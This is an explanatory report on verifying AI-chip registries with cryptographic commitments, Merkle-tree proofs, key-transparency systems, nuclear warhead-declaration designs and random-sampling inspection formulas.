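| 00 | Chip 204, position 001 | 921 + 7 × 1 → 928 |
| 01 | Chip 317, position 011 | 170 + 7 × 3 → 191 |
| 100 | Chip 388 | 353 + 7 × 4 → 381 |
| 101 | Chip 451 | 952 + 7 × 5 → 987 |
| 10 | Branches 100 and 101 | 341 |
| 11 | Nothing | 100 |
| 0 | Branches 00 and 01 | 616 |
| 1 | Branches 10 and 11 | 528 |
| Root | Branches 0 and 1 | 955 |

A chip that is alone in a branch takes up the whole branch, so chip 204 sits at 00 rather than one level further down. Real positions can be 256 bits long, and the tree would be impossibly large without this shortcut.

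Customs officers seize chip 529 and ask the keeper about it. The keeper replies that the chip's position is 110 and sends the VRF proof. The officers check that proof first, since the keeper could otherwise send them to any empty branch. Position 110 lies in branch 11, which the keeper claims is empty. The keeper also sends two hashes, 341 and 616. The officers combine 341 with 100 to get 528, then 616 with 528 to get 955. This matches the published root, so chip 529 is not on the list.

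The officers also ask about chip 612, whose position is 000. Branch 00 is occupied, so the keeper must show that a different chip occupies it. The keeper reveals that chip's position (001), the hash of its record (921), and the hashes 191 and 528. The officers calculate 928, then 616, then 955. The branch's only record is at 001, not 000, so chip 612 is missing too. If the record were salted, the officers would learn that a chip is at 001 but not which one.

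Such an answer for a list of ten million chips needs about 24 hashes, a 96-byte proof of the position and a 64-byte signature on the root, according to Melara and colleagues' formula. The total is less than one kilobyte.

### From the prototype to billions of keys

The CONIKS prototype handled ten million users on one server and took an average of 2.6 seconds to add 1,000 entries and calculate the new root. Google built a directory that closely followed CONIKS but later abandoned it, according to *Speranza* (2023), a paper on software signing. WhatsApp had the first large deployment, and the other big services followed. Meta (2023) announced WhatsApp's directory in April of that year, along with an open-source library for checking it.

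| Service | Since | How often the directory changes | Scale | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | April 2023 | Every 5 minutes (2023 figure) | Billions of users | Cloudflare, and anyone who checks the public proofs |
| iMessage | Late 2023 | Usually within minutes, at most 48 hours | Over 2 billion log entries a week (2023 figure) | Apple's own service at launch |
| Messenger | November 2025 | About every 2 minutes | Billions of entries | Cloudflare |
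| Signal | August 2026 | With each new entry | Hundreds of millions of users | Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits |

The iMessage figures are from Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*, and the number of Signal users is from Cloudflare's list of press releases, *新聞稿*. Meta (2025) reports that every Messenger update adds hundreds of thousands of new keys, because each device a person uses has its own key. At 200,000 keys per update, Messenger would add ten million entries in under two hours, and a foundry's list would be small by comparison.

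### What the auditors check

An auditor does what a witness does for a certificate log, and also checks the changes inside the tree. Meunier and Galicer describe their auditor's two stages in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. When WhatsApp sends a new root, the auditor checks that the root is next in the sequence and that the auditor has not signed a different one for the same epoch. It then adds the time and its signature. Later, a slower program checks that the old tree leads to the new one by valid steps. The auditor receives only hashes, not phone numbers or keys.

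WhatsApp also publishes the proofs in storage meant to prevent anyone from deleting or changing them for at least five years. Since February 2026, a public page has shown which epoch the auditor last verified (Cloudflare, *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security*, 2026).

Apple relied on its own auditor at launch and promised to publish details of public auditing in 2024, but it does not seem to have done so. Unlike browsers, iPhones put hashes of the log into the encrypted part of a small share of messages, so two phones that have seen different versions can detect the difference. Chip traders could copy this cheaply by printing the registry's latest root on every sales contract.

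Signal is the strictest about signatures. Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm that runs one of the auditors without pay, explains that the app checks that all three auditors have endorsed a root's history within the past seven days. A malicious server could still show people different versions of the directory for up to a week before the app began to warn them. Keeping up the split view for longer would require all three auditors to cheat, and one of them is Signal's own. Messaging services tolerate this gap because people want to write to a new contact immediately. Inspectors can wait, so a chip registry could require every auditor's signature on the exact root they use.

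The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* objects that Cloudflare now audits both WhatsApp and Signal, but notes that Signal's design would withstand Cloudflare becoming untrustworthy. The objection is stronger for WhatsApp and Messenger, because Cloudflare is the only outside auditor Meta names for them. For a chip registry, rival governments would each want at least one auditor.

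Treaty parties would also want different rules for restarting a log. According to *Key Transparency Auditor*, Cloudflare's documentation for its auditing service, an operator can mark its log as disabled if the log is corrupted, lost or too big to maintain. That makes sense for a messaging company, whose users can go back to comparing security numbers with each other. Under a treaty, a foundry with the same power could retire an inconvenient log without anyone else's agreement, so disabling a log should require the auditors' consent.

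### What only the user can check

In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Yen (2026) states that auditors cannot tell whether an entry is true. If an attacker adds a false key for Alice by the proper procedure, the auditors see the same kind of update as if she had bought a new phone. Alice has to find the false key herself, because only she knows which phones she owns.

Some services make this easier than others. Signal's app checks its owner's entry automatically, but Bob has to press a button to check Alice's, and he needs her phone number. A user's Apple devices compare the directory with a record that they share with each other and Apple cannot read, but only if the user has turned the feature on. In the version WhatsApp described in 2023, the app looked up its owner's key only when the owner tried to verify a contact, and it could not yet request the key's history. If an attacker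 had replaced Alice's key for an hour and then restored it, her phone might not have checked during that hour, and nobody would have seen the false key that remained in the directory's history.

Even a user who catches a false key may be unable to prove it. By default, CONIKS lets people replace a lost key without the old one, so the provider can claim that the user asked for the change. Melara and colleagues offer a stricter setting in which the old key must sign for the new one. Under that setting, a user who loses their phone and has no copy of the key permanently loses their username.

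None of these services seems to have reported catching a swapped key, so there is as little evidence that the checks catch attackers as there is for Estonia's registries. The directories do show that a company can publish roots for billions of secret records every few minutes, and that outsiders can check the updates without reading the records.

### A directory of chips

A foundry could use the same kind of tree, with the ECID in place of the phone number. A company that buys an accelerator would read its ECID and ask the foundry for the record and its proof. The company could then check that the foundry listed the chip, with the right model and first buyer. A cloud company with 100,000 chips would download less than 100 megabytes to check them all.

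An inspector with a seized chip would also get a definite answer, because this design makes the foundry prove either that the chip is listed or that it isn't, and the inspector can hold it to that answer. In an ordinary salted tree, an uncooperative foundry can say it can't find the chip's record and later claim to have found it in an old backup. If the chip came from that foundry and the inspector read its number correctly, a proof of absence is evidence that the foundry left it off the registry.

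Each daily batch has its own tree, so the foundry must prove that the chip is absent from every one. Proofs for ten years of batches with 1,048,576 leaves each would need about 2.5 megabytes of hashes. The same file would expose a die listed in two batches, because the foundry would have no absence proof for the second.

The foundry would have to restrict lookups, because an inspector with unlimited queries could check all 1,500 positions in a lot of 25 wafers and learn exactly how many dies had passed their tests. Melara and colleagues suggest that providers limit the number of queries or make people identify themselves. Owners may dislike identifying themselves, because a lookup would then tell the foundry who has the chip. Signal avoids this by accepting lookups that aren't tied to an account. A foundry could instead pack a random code with every chip and answer anyone who supplies it.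 It could let treaty inspectors ask without a code about chips they have in hand.

If the registry also tracked changes of ownership, it could use version numbers as WhatsApp does. WhatsApp feeds the phone number and the key's version number into the VRF, so each version has its own place. For a chip sold once since leaving the factory, the keeper would prove that version 2 was present and version 3 was absent. This would prevent the keeper from presenting an earlier owner as the current one. If the keeper made a change and later reversed it, two extra versions would remain in the record.

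A chip registry should not copy the way WhatsApp's directory handles deletion. When somebody deletes an account, WhatsApp overwrites the record with a fixed value called a tombstone. The hash stays in the tree, but nobody can check it against the original data any more, so phones have to accept it on trust. People have good reasons to want their phone numbers erased, but in a chip registry the same feature would mean a foundry could erase any chip's record at a government's request without breaking the rules. The foundry should instead record a scrapped chip as a new version marked "scrapped" and keep the old version.

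### Who has a reason to look

Key transparency works because Alice has a reason to check her record, since a false one would harm her. A lawful chip owner has a similar reason. If the registry shows that its chips went to someone else, the owner may have to explain to export investigators where it got them, and may have trouble reselling them. Large owners already keep inventories of their hardware and could run the check automatically when they install each chip.

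But the owner, like Alice, would have trouble proving that a record is wrong. If it names the wrong buyer, the foundry can claim that the owner's papers are forged. The owner and foundry could avoid this dispute by both signing the record at the time of sale, as in CONIKS's strict setting.

A smuggler benefits from a false record and has no reason to report it. If a bribed clerk changes the first buyer of 500 diverted chips to a respectable company in Malaysia, the people holding the chips won't object. The company might, but it has no reason to look up chips it doesn't know about. To find them, it would have to ask the registry for every chip listed under its name, and the VRF arranges records by chip rather than by buyer. The foundry could send each customer a monthly list of the chips recorded as sold to it, with proofs, but it could leave out the 500. A tree arranged by customer, with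 a committed total for each one, would make that omission harder.

Registry checks by second-hand buyers may be the most useful. Someone spending $20,000 on a used accelerator wants to know before paying whether it is stolen or smuggled, and has no loyalty to the seller. But if nobody confiscates unlisted chips, a buyer who finds one may only ask for a discount.

Governments can also order a provider to falsify a record. Melara and colleagues note that a user who discovers a swapped key can't tell whether the provider acted on its own or under orders. They suggest that a provider could cite users' checks in court, arguing that obeying a secret order would produce public evidence and damage its reputation. Legal experts disagree about whether that would help. A foundry could make the same argument against an order to alter a sold chip's record, as long as the chip's owner was likely to check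 it.

A chip that was never sold openly has no such owner to check its record. If a foundry left 20,000 chips for its own government's secret data centre off the list, auditors would still see valid updates, and every lawful owner would find its own record correct. The foundry could truthfully prove that each of the 20,000 chips was absent from the list, but an inspector would have to hold one of them to know which number to ask about.

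## Nuclear declarations: committing now and revealing later

A government hiding chips from a treaty partner is much like one hiding weapons, and arms-control researchers have been designing sealed declarations of weapons since 1990. No treaty seems to have used one yet, but the designs are detailed and were made for governments that expect each other to cheat.

### Sealed tables of tanks

In 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating limits on tanks, aircraft and other conventional weapons in Europe. Garwin (1990), in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, expected each alliance to have about 60,000 items to account for. He rejected a full count because both armies would have to stand still during it. A count on a known date would also be easy to evade. He recalled that when limits on American forces in Southeast Asia applied at the end of each month, people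 commonly flew out just beforehand.

Garwin proposed that each battalion encrypt a daily table of its equipment, with an identification number for every item, and that its government give the encrypted table to the other side. Inspectors would later choose a battalion, or point to a place on the map and ask which battalion was responsible for it. The government would then hand over the unencrypted table and the key. The inspectors would encrypt the table, check that the result matched the version they held, and compare the table with the tanks in the field.

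Each battalion could have its own key, so opening one table would not expose the others. Garwin suggested that governments that feared code-breakers delete every other character of the encrypted table before handing it over. The remaining half would be enough for the comparison but not to recover the table. A hash serves the same purpose with less data. Garwin's tables came to about 6 megabytes a day, while a Merkle root over all 60,000 items is 32 bytes.

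The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) applied the idea to nuclear warheads. In 1995, the United States had proposed a confidential exchange of stockpile figures, but Russia had declined to discuss the draft. The council argued that states won't exchange detailed lists until they trust each other, and can't build that trust without the lists. They could exchange totals first and lists of individual weapons years later, but totals are the easiest figures to falsify. By the time they exchanged the lists, they would also have missed the chance to check years of assembly and dismantling.

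The council suggested that each state add a random value to every warhead's record, hand over a hash of each record at the start, and open a few records at a time. Dummy records could hide the number of warheads. A state would have to decide whether to tell the truth before it knew which records the other side would ask to see.

*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) gave another reason to commit early. A state that had committed early could later prove the history of a particular warhead, which would make it harder to present a decoy for dismantling.

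### A sealed map of North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a sealed declaration designed for talks between the United States and North Korea. American negotiators had asked for a full list of nuclear sites early in the process. For North Korea, such a list would also be a list of targets, which the United States would keep if the talks collapsed.

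Their design places a grid over a rectangle around North Korea, from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. The grid has 420 × 360 = 151,200 points, each standing for about one square mile. A point's column and row, written as nine binary digits each, form an 18-digit path through a Merkle tree to a leaf that belongs to that point alone.

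North Korea would put a commitment in every leaf. Philippe and colleagues expected 100 to 200 real sites, so well over 99% of the leaves would hold commitments to "nothing", which outsiders could not tell apart from commitments to real sites. Anyone could work out the path for any place on the map, and only the contents would be secret. In a messaging directory, by contrast, a secret function decides where each name goes.

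A leaf for a real site has two layers, so that North Korea can reveal them at different times:

- leaf = H(m₀)
- m₀ = (North Korea's random value, the other side's random value, type of facility, coordinates, status, H(m₁))
- m₁ = (numbers of warheads and missiles, amounts and isotopes of uranium and plutonium)

The other side's random value shows that the commitment is recent, and North Korea's own value is the salt. m₁ should have a salt too, because otherwise American analysts could work out the inventory by trial and error once m₀ was open. With 50 possible numbers of warheads, 100 of missiles, 1,000 amounts of uranium and 100 of plutonium, there would be 500 million combinations, and one gaming card could hash them all in a fraction of a second.

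### One suspected site

Suppose North Korea publishes its root in February. In June, an American satellite photographs trucks outside a tunnel at 41°00′ north, 127°20′ east. The point is 200 minutes from the western edge of the map and 150 minutes from the northern edge. In binary, these numbers are 011001000 and 010010110, so the path is 011001000010010110.

The United States names the point and asks whether the site is in the declaration. North Korea opens m₀ and supplies 18 hashes (576 bytes), and the United States checks them against February's root.

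If m₀ describes a storage site, the two governments plan an inspection. Shortly before the inspection, North Korea opens m₁, which might list six warheads. The Americans check that the hash of m₁ matches the one in m₀, and their inspectors count the warheads. If they find seven, either the declaration was false or North Korea has moved a warhead there since February. Philippe and colleagues propose that North Korea agree not to move anything between sites, and satellites could monitor for such movements.

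If the leaf is a commitment to nothing, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening at the site. The trucks may have an innocent explanation, such as a mine. But if inspectors find warheads, they have proof that North Korea left the site out of its declaration.

Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk would make a complete declaration in North Korea's own interest, but that depends on what North Korea thinks the United States can see. North Korea would be wise to list every site that a satellite might have photographed, but it could still leave out a site it believed nobody had noticed. The United States couldn't solve this by asking about random points, since only about one point in 1,000 has a site.

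North Korea could also declare too many sites. Because inspectors must wait to visit a listed site but can inspect an unlisted one immediately, it could fill thousands of leaves with imaginary storage sites and nearly always answer that a place was on the list. The United States could prevent this by requiring a committed total, as in a sum tree, because a declaration of 5,000 sites would not be believable.

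The order of inspections matters too. Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would gain more confidence by choosing sites at random, while North Korea might prefer to begin with already known or less sensitive ones. If North Korea chose the first ten sites, ten correct entries would be weak evidence about the other 140.

A country could declare its data centres in the same way. A rectangle around China would have about 8 million points and 24-digit paths, and a computer could still build the tree in under a minute. But one square mile of a Chinese city contains hundreds of buildings. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted also covers clusters only slightly larger than 16 H100s. These clusters fit into a few servers, and a satellite can't see them. A sealed map would work for large sites, but for small clusters the declaration has to track the chips.

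### A passport for every warhead

Perry and Zhukov designed a declaration that follows individual warheads. Each warhead has a "passport", and whenever someone moves it, repairs it or changes its status, the country that owns it adds an entry. The entry records the time, place, status, operation and people responsible, along with the serial numbers of certain parts. It also includes the commitment to the previous entry:

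Cᵢ = root(time, place, status, parts, operation, personnel, exception, Cᵢ₋₁)

Each field has its own salt, and the country sends only Cᵢ to the other side.

*Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) includes an invented passport for a Russian cruise-missile warhead, with 27 entries between September 2017 and June 2022. The warhead goes from its assembly site to a storage site and then to the Ukrainka air base. It has two replaceable parts removed in 2021 and returns to the assembly site in 2022.

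The other side already holds a commitment to every entry, so Russia could not change one even without the links between them. The links fix the order of the entries and which warhead each one belongs to. Without them, Russia could open a genuine record of dismantling and claim that it belonged to a different warhead.

Because Russia also hides the link, the Americans see only hashes and can't tell whether 20 commitments concern one warhead or 20. Perry and Zhukov call the commitments unlinkable, and they want to hide even the number of warheads. That number is hard to hide in their setup, because each country begins by sending a commitment to each warhead's initial record, and the other side can count these commitments. William Moon, who led the team that demonstrated the system, presented this count as an advantage. A country that wanted to hide the number would need dummy records like those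 the National Research Council suggested.

The timing of a commitment can also reveal which warhead it concerns. If Russia sends a commitment just as a train leaves a storage site, an observer with a satellite photograph may be able to connect it to the train. Perry and Zhukov want countries to commit as soon as an event occurs, while Moon expected a delay of 30 to 90 days. That delay would hide the connection better but give Russia up to three months to change the entry before committing to it.

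### Asking about one entry

At agreed intervals, each country can challenge some of the other's commitments. It names a commitment and the fields it wants to see, and the other country opens only those fields.

Perry and Zhukov give the example of an American warhead undergoing maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. The United States commits to one entry when it marks the warhead inactive and to another when the maintenance is finished. Russia later challenges the second entry and asks for the operation, the place and the link to the earlier entry. It learns that the operation was maintenance in Texas and which earlier commitment the entry links to. Russia can then infer that the earlier entry also gave Texas as the place, because the treaty's rules allow the place to change only when the warhead is transported.

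Moon compared this to the game Battleship, in which every answer helps a player choose the next question. The challenger doesn't have to explain why it is asking. American analysts could ask about a movement they had watched years ago, and Russia would not know that they already had the answer. A country that falsified entries would have to guess which ones its rival could check.

### Proving that an entry follows the rules

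Challenges open only a few entries, so each new commitment comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden entry follows the treaty's rules. For example:

- The entry is later than the one before it.
- A transfer of custody names two different people.
- An inventory check follows every change of custodian.
- A journey takes no less and no more time than the treaty allows for that route.
- An active warhead has its tritium and batteries.

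To make the proof, software turns the rules into constraints, which are small equations in hidden numbers. The equation d × (1 − d) = 0 is true only if d is 0 or 1, so it forces the hidden value d to be a binary digit. To show that two people, p₁ and p₂, are different, the country proves that it knows a number k for which (p₁ − p₂) × k = 1. No such k exists if they are the same. Other constraints recalculate the hashes, which ties the equations to the commitment that the other side holds.

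Perry and Zhukov's prototype has about 23 million constraints for each country. On a rented server with 64 gigabytes of memory, it took over four minutes to calculate the hidden values and 33 minutes to make the proof. The proof was 384 bytes long and took 23 milliseconds to check.

Storing 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take an estimated 22.3 gigabytes. That figure includes a reply to a challenge on every update, but assumes that the country checking the proofs deletes each one afterwards. Keeping them all would add only about 42 gigabytes, and the country would not have to ask its rival to make them again. Producing that many proofs is harder than storing them, and would keep about 260 servers busy all day.

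Sometimes a country can't follow the rules. In another of Perry and Zhukov's examples, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours, so its journey takes longer than the treaty allows. Russia marks the entry as an exception and opens the explanation. The United States can accept it or refer it to a joint commission.

A valid proof shows that an entry is consistent with the rules, but a false entry can be consistent too. Russia could claim that a warhead spent the winter in storage when it was really on a bomber base, and the proof could still be valid. The proof rules out only inconsistent entries, so challenges and inspections are needed to check whether an entry is true.

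The rules that Perry and Zhukov list also leave a gap. They compare each entry with the one before it, but they don't require that the other side already hold the earlier entry, or that only one entry follow it. A country could therefore create two versions of the same passport, with the warhead dismantled in one and active in the other. The other side would notice only if it opened the links in both. The cryptocurrency Zcash prevents people from spending a coin twice in a similar way. Each payment publishes a one-time code derived from the coin, so a second payment with the same coin would produce the same code.

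The proof system also needs public parameters generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The two countries should therefore generate the parameters together, in a procedure that is safe as long as at least one of them destroys its share of the secret. They would have to repeat the procedure whenever they changed the rules.

### The demonstration in Washington

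The demonstration for the US State Department took place on 13 December 2022, according to Brown's March 2023 report, although Perry and Zhukov date it to 2023. The team showed 50 invented passports, half American and half Russian, to 25 people from the White House, government departments, national laboratories and other organisations. It had also prepared 50 sample challenges.

The demonstration is good evidence that the software works, but it couldn't test whether two hostile militaries would use it honestly. The team's only Russian contact was through the Russian Academy of Sciences, and the two sides had not discussed cryptography. Nobody had yet tried to break the system. Moon told the audience that it was a building block and would need inspections around it. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider system that members of the team designed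 later.

### Two hash functions for two governments

The United States and Russia each have their own standard hash functions, and each suspects that the other's may contain a back door. Perry and Zhukov use both:

H(x) = SHA-256(x) ‖ GOST(x)

GOST is a Russian hash standard from 1994, chosen because the new code could be tested against existing implementations. To open a commitment to different data, a cheater would need two inputs that share both a SHA-256 hash and a GOST hash, so the commitment stays binding as long as finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible for at least one of the functions.

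Because the country publishes both hashes, the data stays secret only if neither hash leaks information about it. Perry and Zhukov's claim that a weakness in one function does not affect overall security is therefore true only of binding in this construction. Philippe and colleagues refer to more elaborate combinations that keep each security property as long as one of the functions has it. American and Russian negotiators would be wise to use one of those, since each country would be hashing its own secrets with a function that its rival had designed.

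Pairing two hash functions also helps when one becomes insecure over time. The National Research Council gave SHA-1 as an example of a secure function in 2005, and in 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Old commitments remained safe, but a state making a new declaration with SHA-1 could have prepared two versions with the same hash and chosen later which to reveal. Pairing SHA-1 with a sound function would have prevented this.

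The obvious pair of hash functions for a chip registry is SHA-256 and SM3, China's standard. Adding SM3 would cost a foundry almost nothing and give China a function it trusts.

### Whether anyone would keep a second set of books

A commitment fixes what a country entered, whether or not it is accurate. Perry and Zhukov argue that the entries would be accurate because the United States and Russia already keep databases, DIAMONDS and AICMS, of their warheads for their own use. If a database gave the wrong location for a warhead, the country might lose track of it, and thieves or terrorists might get hold of it. Foreign satellites and intercepted messages might also expose the false entry.

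Russia has had good reason to take this seriously. According to the Stimson Center, unclassified estimates put the Soviet stockpile in 1990 at about 40,000 warheads, some of them in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Someone at the demonstration asked whether Russia could keep a separate system for undeclared warheads. Brown says the team replied that Russia would have to keep the two systems from conflicting anywhere, which would be difficult. The team acknowledged that preventing such cheating entirely would take additional measures.

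The argument is persuasive for warheads that share trains, guards and repair shops with declared ones. If a hidden warhead needs fresh tritium, somebody has to take it from the common supply and explain where it went. The argument is less persuasive for 50 warheads that never leave one remote site, with their own guards and a ledger in a safe.

A state might be able to cheat without a false database. It could keep one accurate database, mark some warheads as secret, and have the software skip them when it makes the commitments. The people who move and guard the warheads would still have correct information, so the risk of losing one would not increase. The state would only have to make sure that the remaining entries didn't reveal the omission.

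A foundry could make the same kind of commitment about its chips. It has commercial reasons to keep accurate records, but losing a chip is only a small expense, far less serious than losing a warhead that could destroy a city. Satellites also can't detect individual chips leaving a factory.

Other companies' records are the closest substitute for satellites. If a foundry leaves 20,000 chips off its list, the chip designer, the packaging company and the memory supplier may all have records that include them. To hide the chips, the foundry's government would have to control those companies too, or persuade them to help. This would be difficult for Taiwan, because TSMC makes chips for American designers, who keep their own records. It would be much easier for China to hide Huawei chips made by SMIC, since both companies are Chinese. This kind of check is therefore weakest for China, whose declaration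 the United States would most want to verify.

Another difference is that a military uses a warhead's record for as long as the warhead exists, while a foundry rarely needs a chip's production record after the warranty expires. An error in the warhead's record therefore stays dangerous, but changing the chip's record ten years later would harm nobody inside the company. An early commitment protects the chip's record after the foundry no longer has its own reason to keep it accurate.

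### A passport for a chip

Perry and Zhukov's passport could be adapted for chips with few changes. The ECID would identify the chip, and the circuit board's serial number could take the place of the warhead's replaceable parts. The passport would still record the time, place, status, operation, exception and link. The table shows what each event could add.

| Event | What the entry adds | What the proof shows |
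|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | ECID, model, first buyer | The chip is in one of the foundry's published batches |
| Sale or resale | Seller, buyer, country, any export licence | The seller was the last owner, and the country is permitted or licensed |
| Inventory check | Date, data centre | The owner is the same, and the last check was no more than 90 days ago |
| Repair | Old and new board numbers | The ECID is the same |
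| Scrapping | Recycler, date, witness | The recycler is an approved one, and no entry can follow |

Suppose a cloud company in Ireland sells a four-year-old accelerator to a university in Brazil. Both sign the registry entry, and the proof shows that the Irish company owned the chip and that Brazil is on the permitted list, without revealing either party's name. The university must then do an inventory check, as a new custodian does for a warhead. If the chip later turns up in a country under export controls, investigators can ask for the details of the sale to be revealed.

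Owners would probably be most tempted to lie about scrapping chips. An owner could record 1,000 chips as destroyed and move them to a secret data centre, and the passport would give inspectors a reason to stop looking for them. An approved recycler should therefore read each chip's ECID before crushing the chip, with a witness from the other side present. Perry and Zhukov's rules similarly allow certain operations, such as dismantling, only at designated sites.

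A warhead usually belongs to one government for its whole life, but a chip may have several owners. To prove that a new entry follows from the last one, the buyer needs the last entry and its random values, which the seller may not want to share. The registry could keep this information for everyone, but it would then know who owned every chip. If the owners kept it themselves, and one company went bankrupt and lost its backup, there could be thousands of chips whose passports nobody could continue.

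A smuggler can also stop making entries. The 90-day rule is meant to catch this, but unlinkable commitments would hide the gap, because no outsider could tell which passport had stopped receiving entries. The registry could make each chip's entries publicly linkable, although this would reveal how often the chip was sold. Alternatively, every owner could commit each quarter to a complete list of its chips and to the total. If a chip disappeared from a list without an entry for its sale or scrapping, the totals would not balance.

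### Millions of passports

The fictional Russian warhead had 27 entries in less than five years, or about one every two months. At that rate, a country with 5,000 warheads would make 30,000 entries a year, and two servers like Perry and Zhukov's could produce all the proofs.

A registry of ten million chips with quarterly inventory checks would have at least 40 million entries a year and would need about 2,800 of the same servers running day and night. If each rents for 70 cents an hour, that comes to roughly $17 million a year, or 43 cents per entry. The cost is large for a small agency but very small compared with the price of the chips.

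The registry could reduce the proving time by using a different hash function. Most common hash functions are awkward to express as equations. Perry and Zhukov report that an inclusion proof takes about 826,000 constraints with SHA-256 and 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. Even on a more cautious comparison, Poseidon needs less than a hundredth as many. If the proving time fell in proportion, about 30 servers would be enough. However, Poseidon is newer than SHA-256, and the American and Chinese governments would have to trust a function that neither has adopted as a standard.

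One computer could check a year's worth of proofs in 11 days, and the proofs and commitments together would take up less than 20 gigabytes.

Exceptions would be harder to handle. Chips get lost in the post, companies miss deadlines, and warehouses burn down. If one entry in 1,000 were an exception, the registry would have 40,000 a year, or about 110 a day. A joint commission of diplomats that could discuss a delayed warhead train could not keep up with 110 late inventory checks a day. The treaty would need automatic rules for small cases, such as a grace period for a single late check, and a limit on how many exceptions one owner could claim. Without that limit, a smuggler could report a few chips as lost every week and never have to explain them.

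## Matching real chips to the committed list

A foundry can use an old root to prove that it listed a chip in 2026, but the root can't show where the chip is now, so inspectors have to go and look. Since they can't inspect every chip, they need to know who should have each one, choose some at random, and make sure the owner shows them the listed chips rather than substitutes.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early design for such inspections, intended to catch companies or governments that break agreed rules when training large AI models.

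### An owner for every chip

In Shavit's design, an international consortium of governments watches the factories that can make advanced chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. The consortium follows the wafers to the plants that cut and package them. If a wafer or die goes missing, the last company that held it is responsible. When a chip reaches its final owner, the consortium enters the chip's identifier and the owner's name in a directory and updates the entry if the owner sells or breaks the chip.

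In a survey of verification methods for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart describe a registry that also records locations. Data-centre operators would supply the entries, and inspectors would check a random sample in person. In 2024, they thought countries could set this up in less than a year. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is a little more cautious, rating physical inspection as possible now but chip registries as still needing some engineering.

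The most extensive registry comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). A FlexHEG is a proposed security processor that sits beside an AI chip and can report on or restrict what the chip does. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that countries could do without a registry only if nobody could tamper with FlexHEGs, FlexHEGs blocked every violation, and chips without them posed no danger. They think all three conditions are very unlikely to hold when countries first rely on FlexHEGs.

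| Proposal | What the registry lists | Main source of entries | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International registry from the first section | Transfers of chips | Producers, sellers and resellers | Audits of the ledger |
| Shavit | Chips and their owners | Governments that follow chips from the factory | Random inspection of chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips, owners and locations | Data-centre operators | Random inspection, with cameras if needed |
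| Aarne and Petrie | Chips, data centres, factories and chipmaking machines | For existing chips, a census based on chipmakers' records | Random inspection of each kind |

An audit of transfers can reveal that a buyer and a seller gave conflicting reports, but not that the buyer has since moved the chips to a secret site. The other three proposals can detect such a move because inspectors go to see the hardware.

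Aarne and Petrie expect their census to find most existing chips, because a few multinational companies own the vast majority. They warn that governments may press companies to falsify records. Commitments made beforehand would expose any later changes to those records. A commitment to the directory would also stop its keeper from assigning a missing chip to a different owner after an inspector asks about it.

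### How many chips to check

Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them, or 1%, to another country. If an inspector picks one chip from the list at random, it has a 99% chance of being where it should be. The chance that n randomly chosen chips are all present is about 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. So 299 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

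More generally, if a share m of the listed chips is missing and inspectors want to find at least one with probability p, they need n checks, where:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − m)

| Share of listed chips missing | Missing from a list of one million | Checks for 95% probability | Checks for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
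| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If the same share of chips is missing, a list of one million chips needs about as many checks as a list of 100,000. But if a cheat moves a tenth as many chips from a given list, inspectors need about ten times as many checks. Random inspection is therefore much better at catching large diversions than small ones. If just 16 chips, roughly the smallest cluster covered by the draft treaty from the first section, were missing from a list of ten million, inspectors would need well over a million checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

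Chips also go missing for innocent reasons, for example when a technician throws away a broken one and forgets to report it. If this happened to one chip in 1,000, an honest owner would have about a one in four chance of failing at least one of 299 checks. A single missing chip should therefore lead to a second, larger sample rather than an accusation.

### Shavit's formula

Shavit wanted to catch training runs, so the formula counts chips that hold evidence of a training run. Each chip's firmware would save a hash of part of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) at random moments. An inspector would first check that the chip's serial number matched the one requested, which would also show that the owner hadn't secretly sold the chip. The inspector would then compare the saved hashes with the owner's training records and look for signs of tampering.

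The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is s, where:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

Here p is the desired probability of detection, H is the limit on the size of a training run, a is the number of operations a chip performs per day, and C is the number of chips the owner has. T is the length of the run in days, Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period, and f is the average number of hashes a chip saves per day.

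In one of Shavit's examples, the owner has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The calculation goes as follows:

1. An H100 performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations per day, so a run of that size takes about 115,000 chip-days. To finish in 30 days, the owner needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of its stock.
2. Each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips in the run save at least one in 30 days.
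3. About 3.6% of all the owner's chips therefore hold evidence. Some 62 random checks a month will find at least one of them with 90% probability.

That comes to about 758 checks a year. Shavit's table gives 771, apparently because it uses an approximation that works best when the share of chips with evidence is very small.

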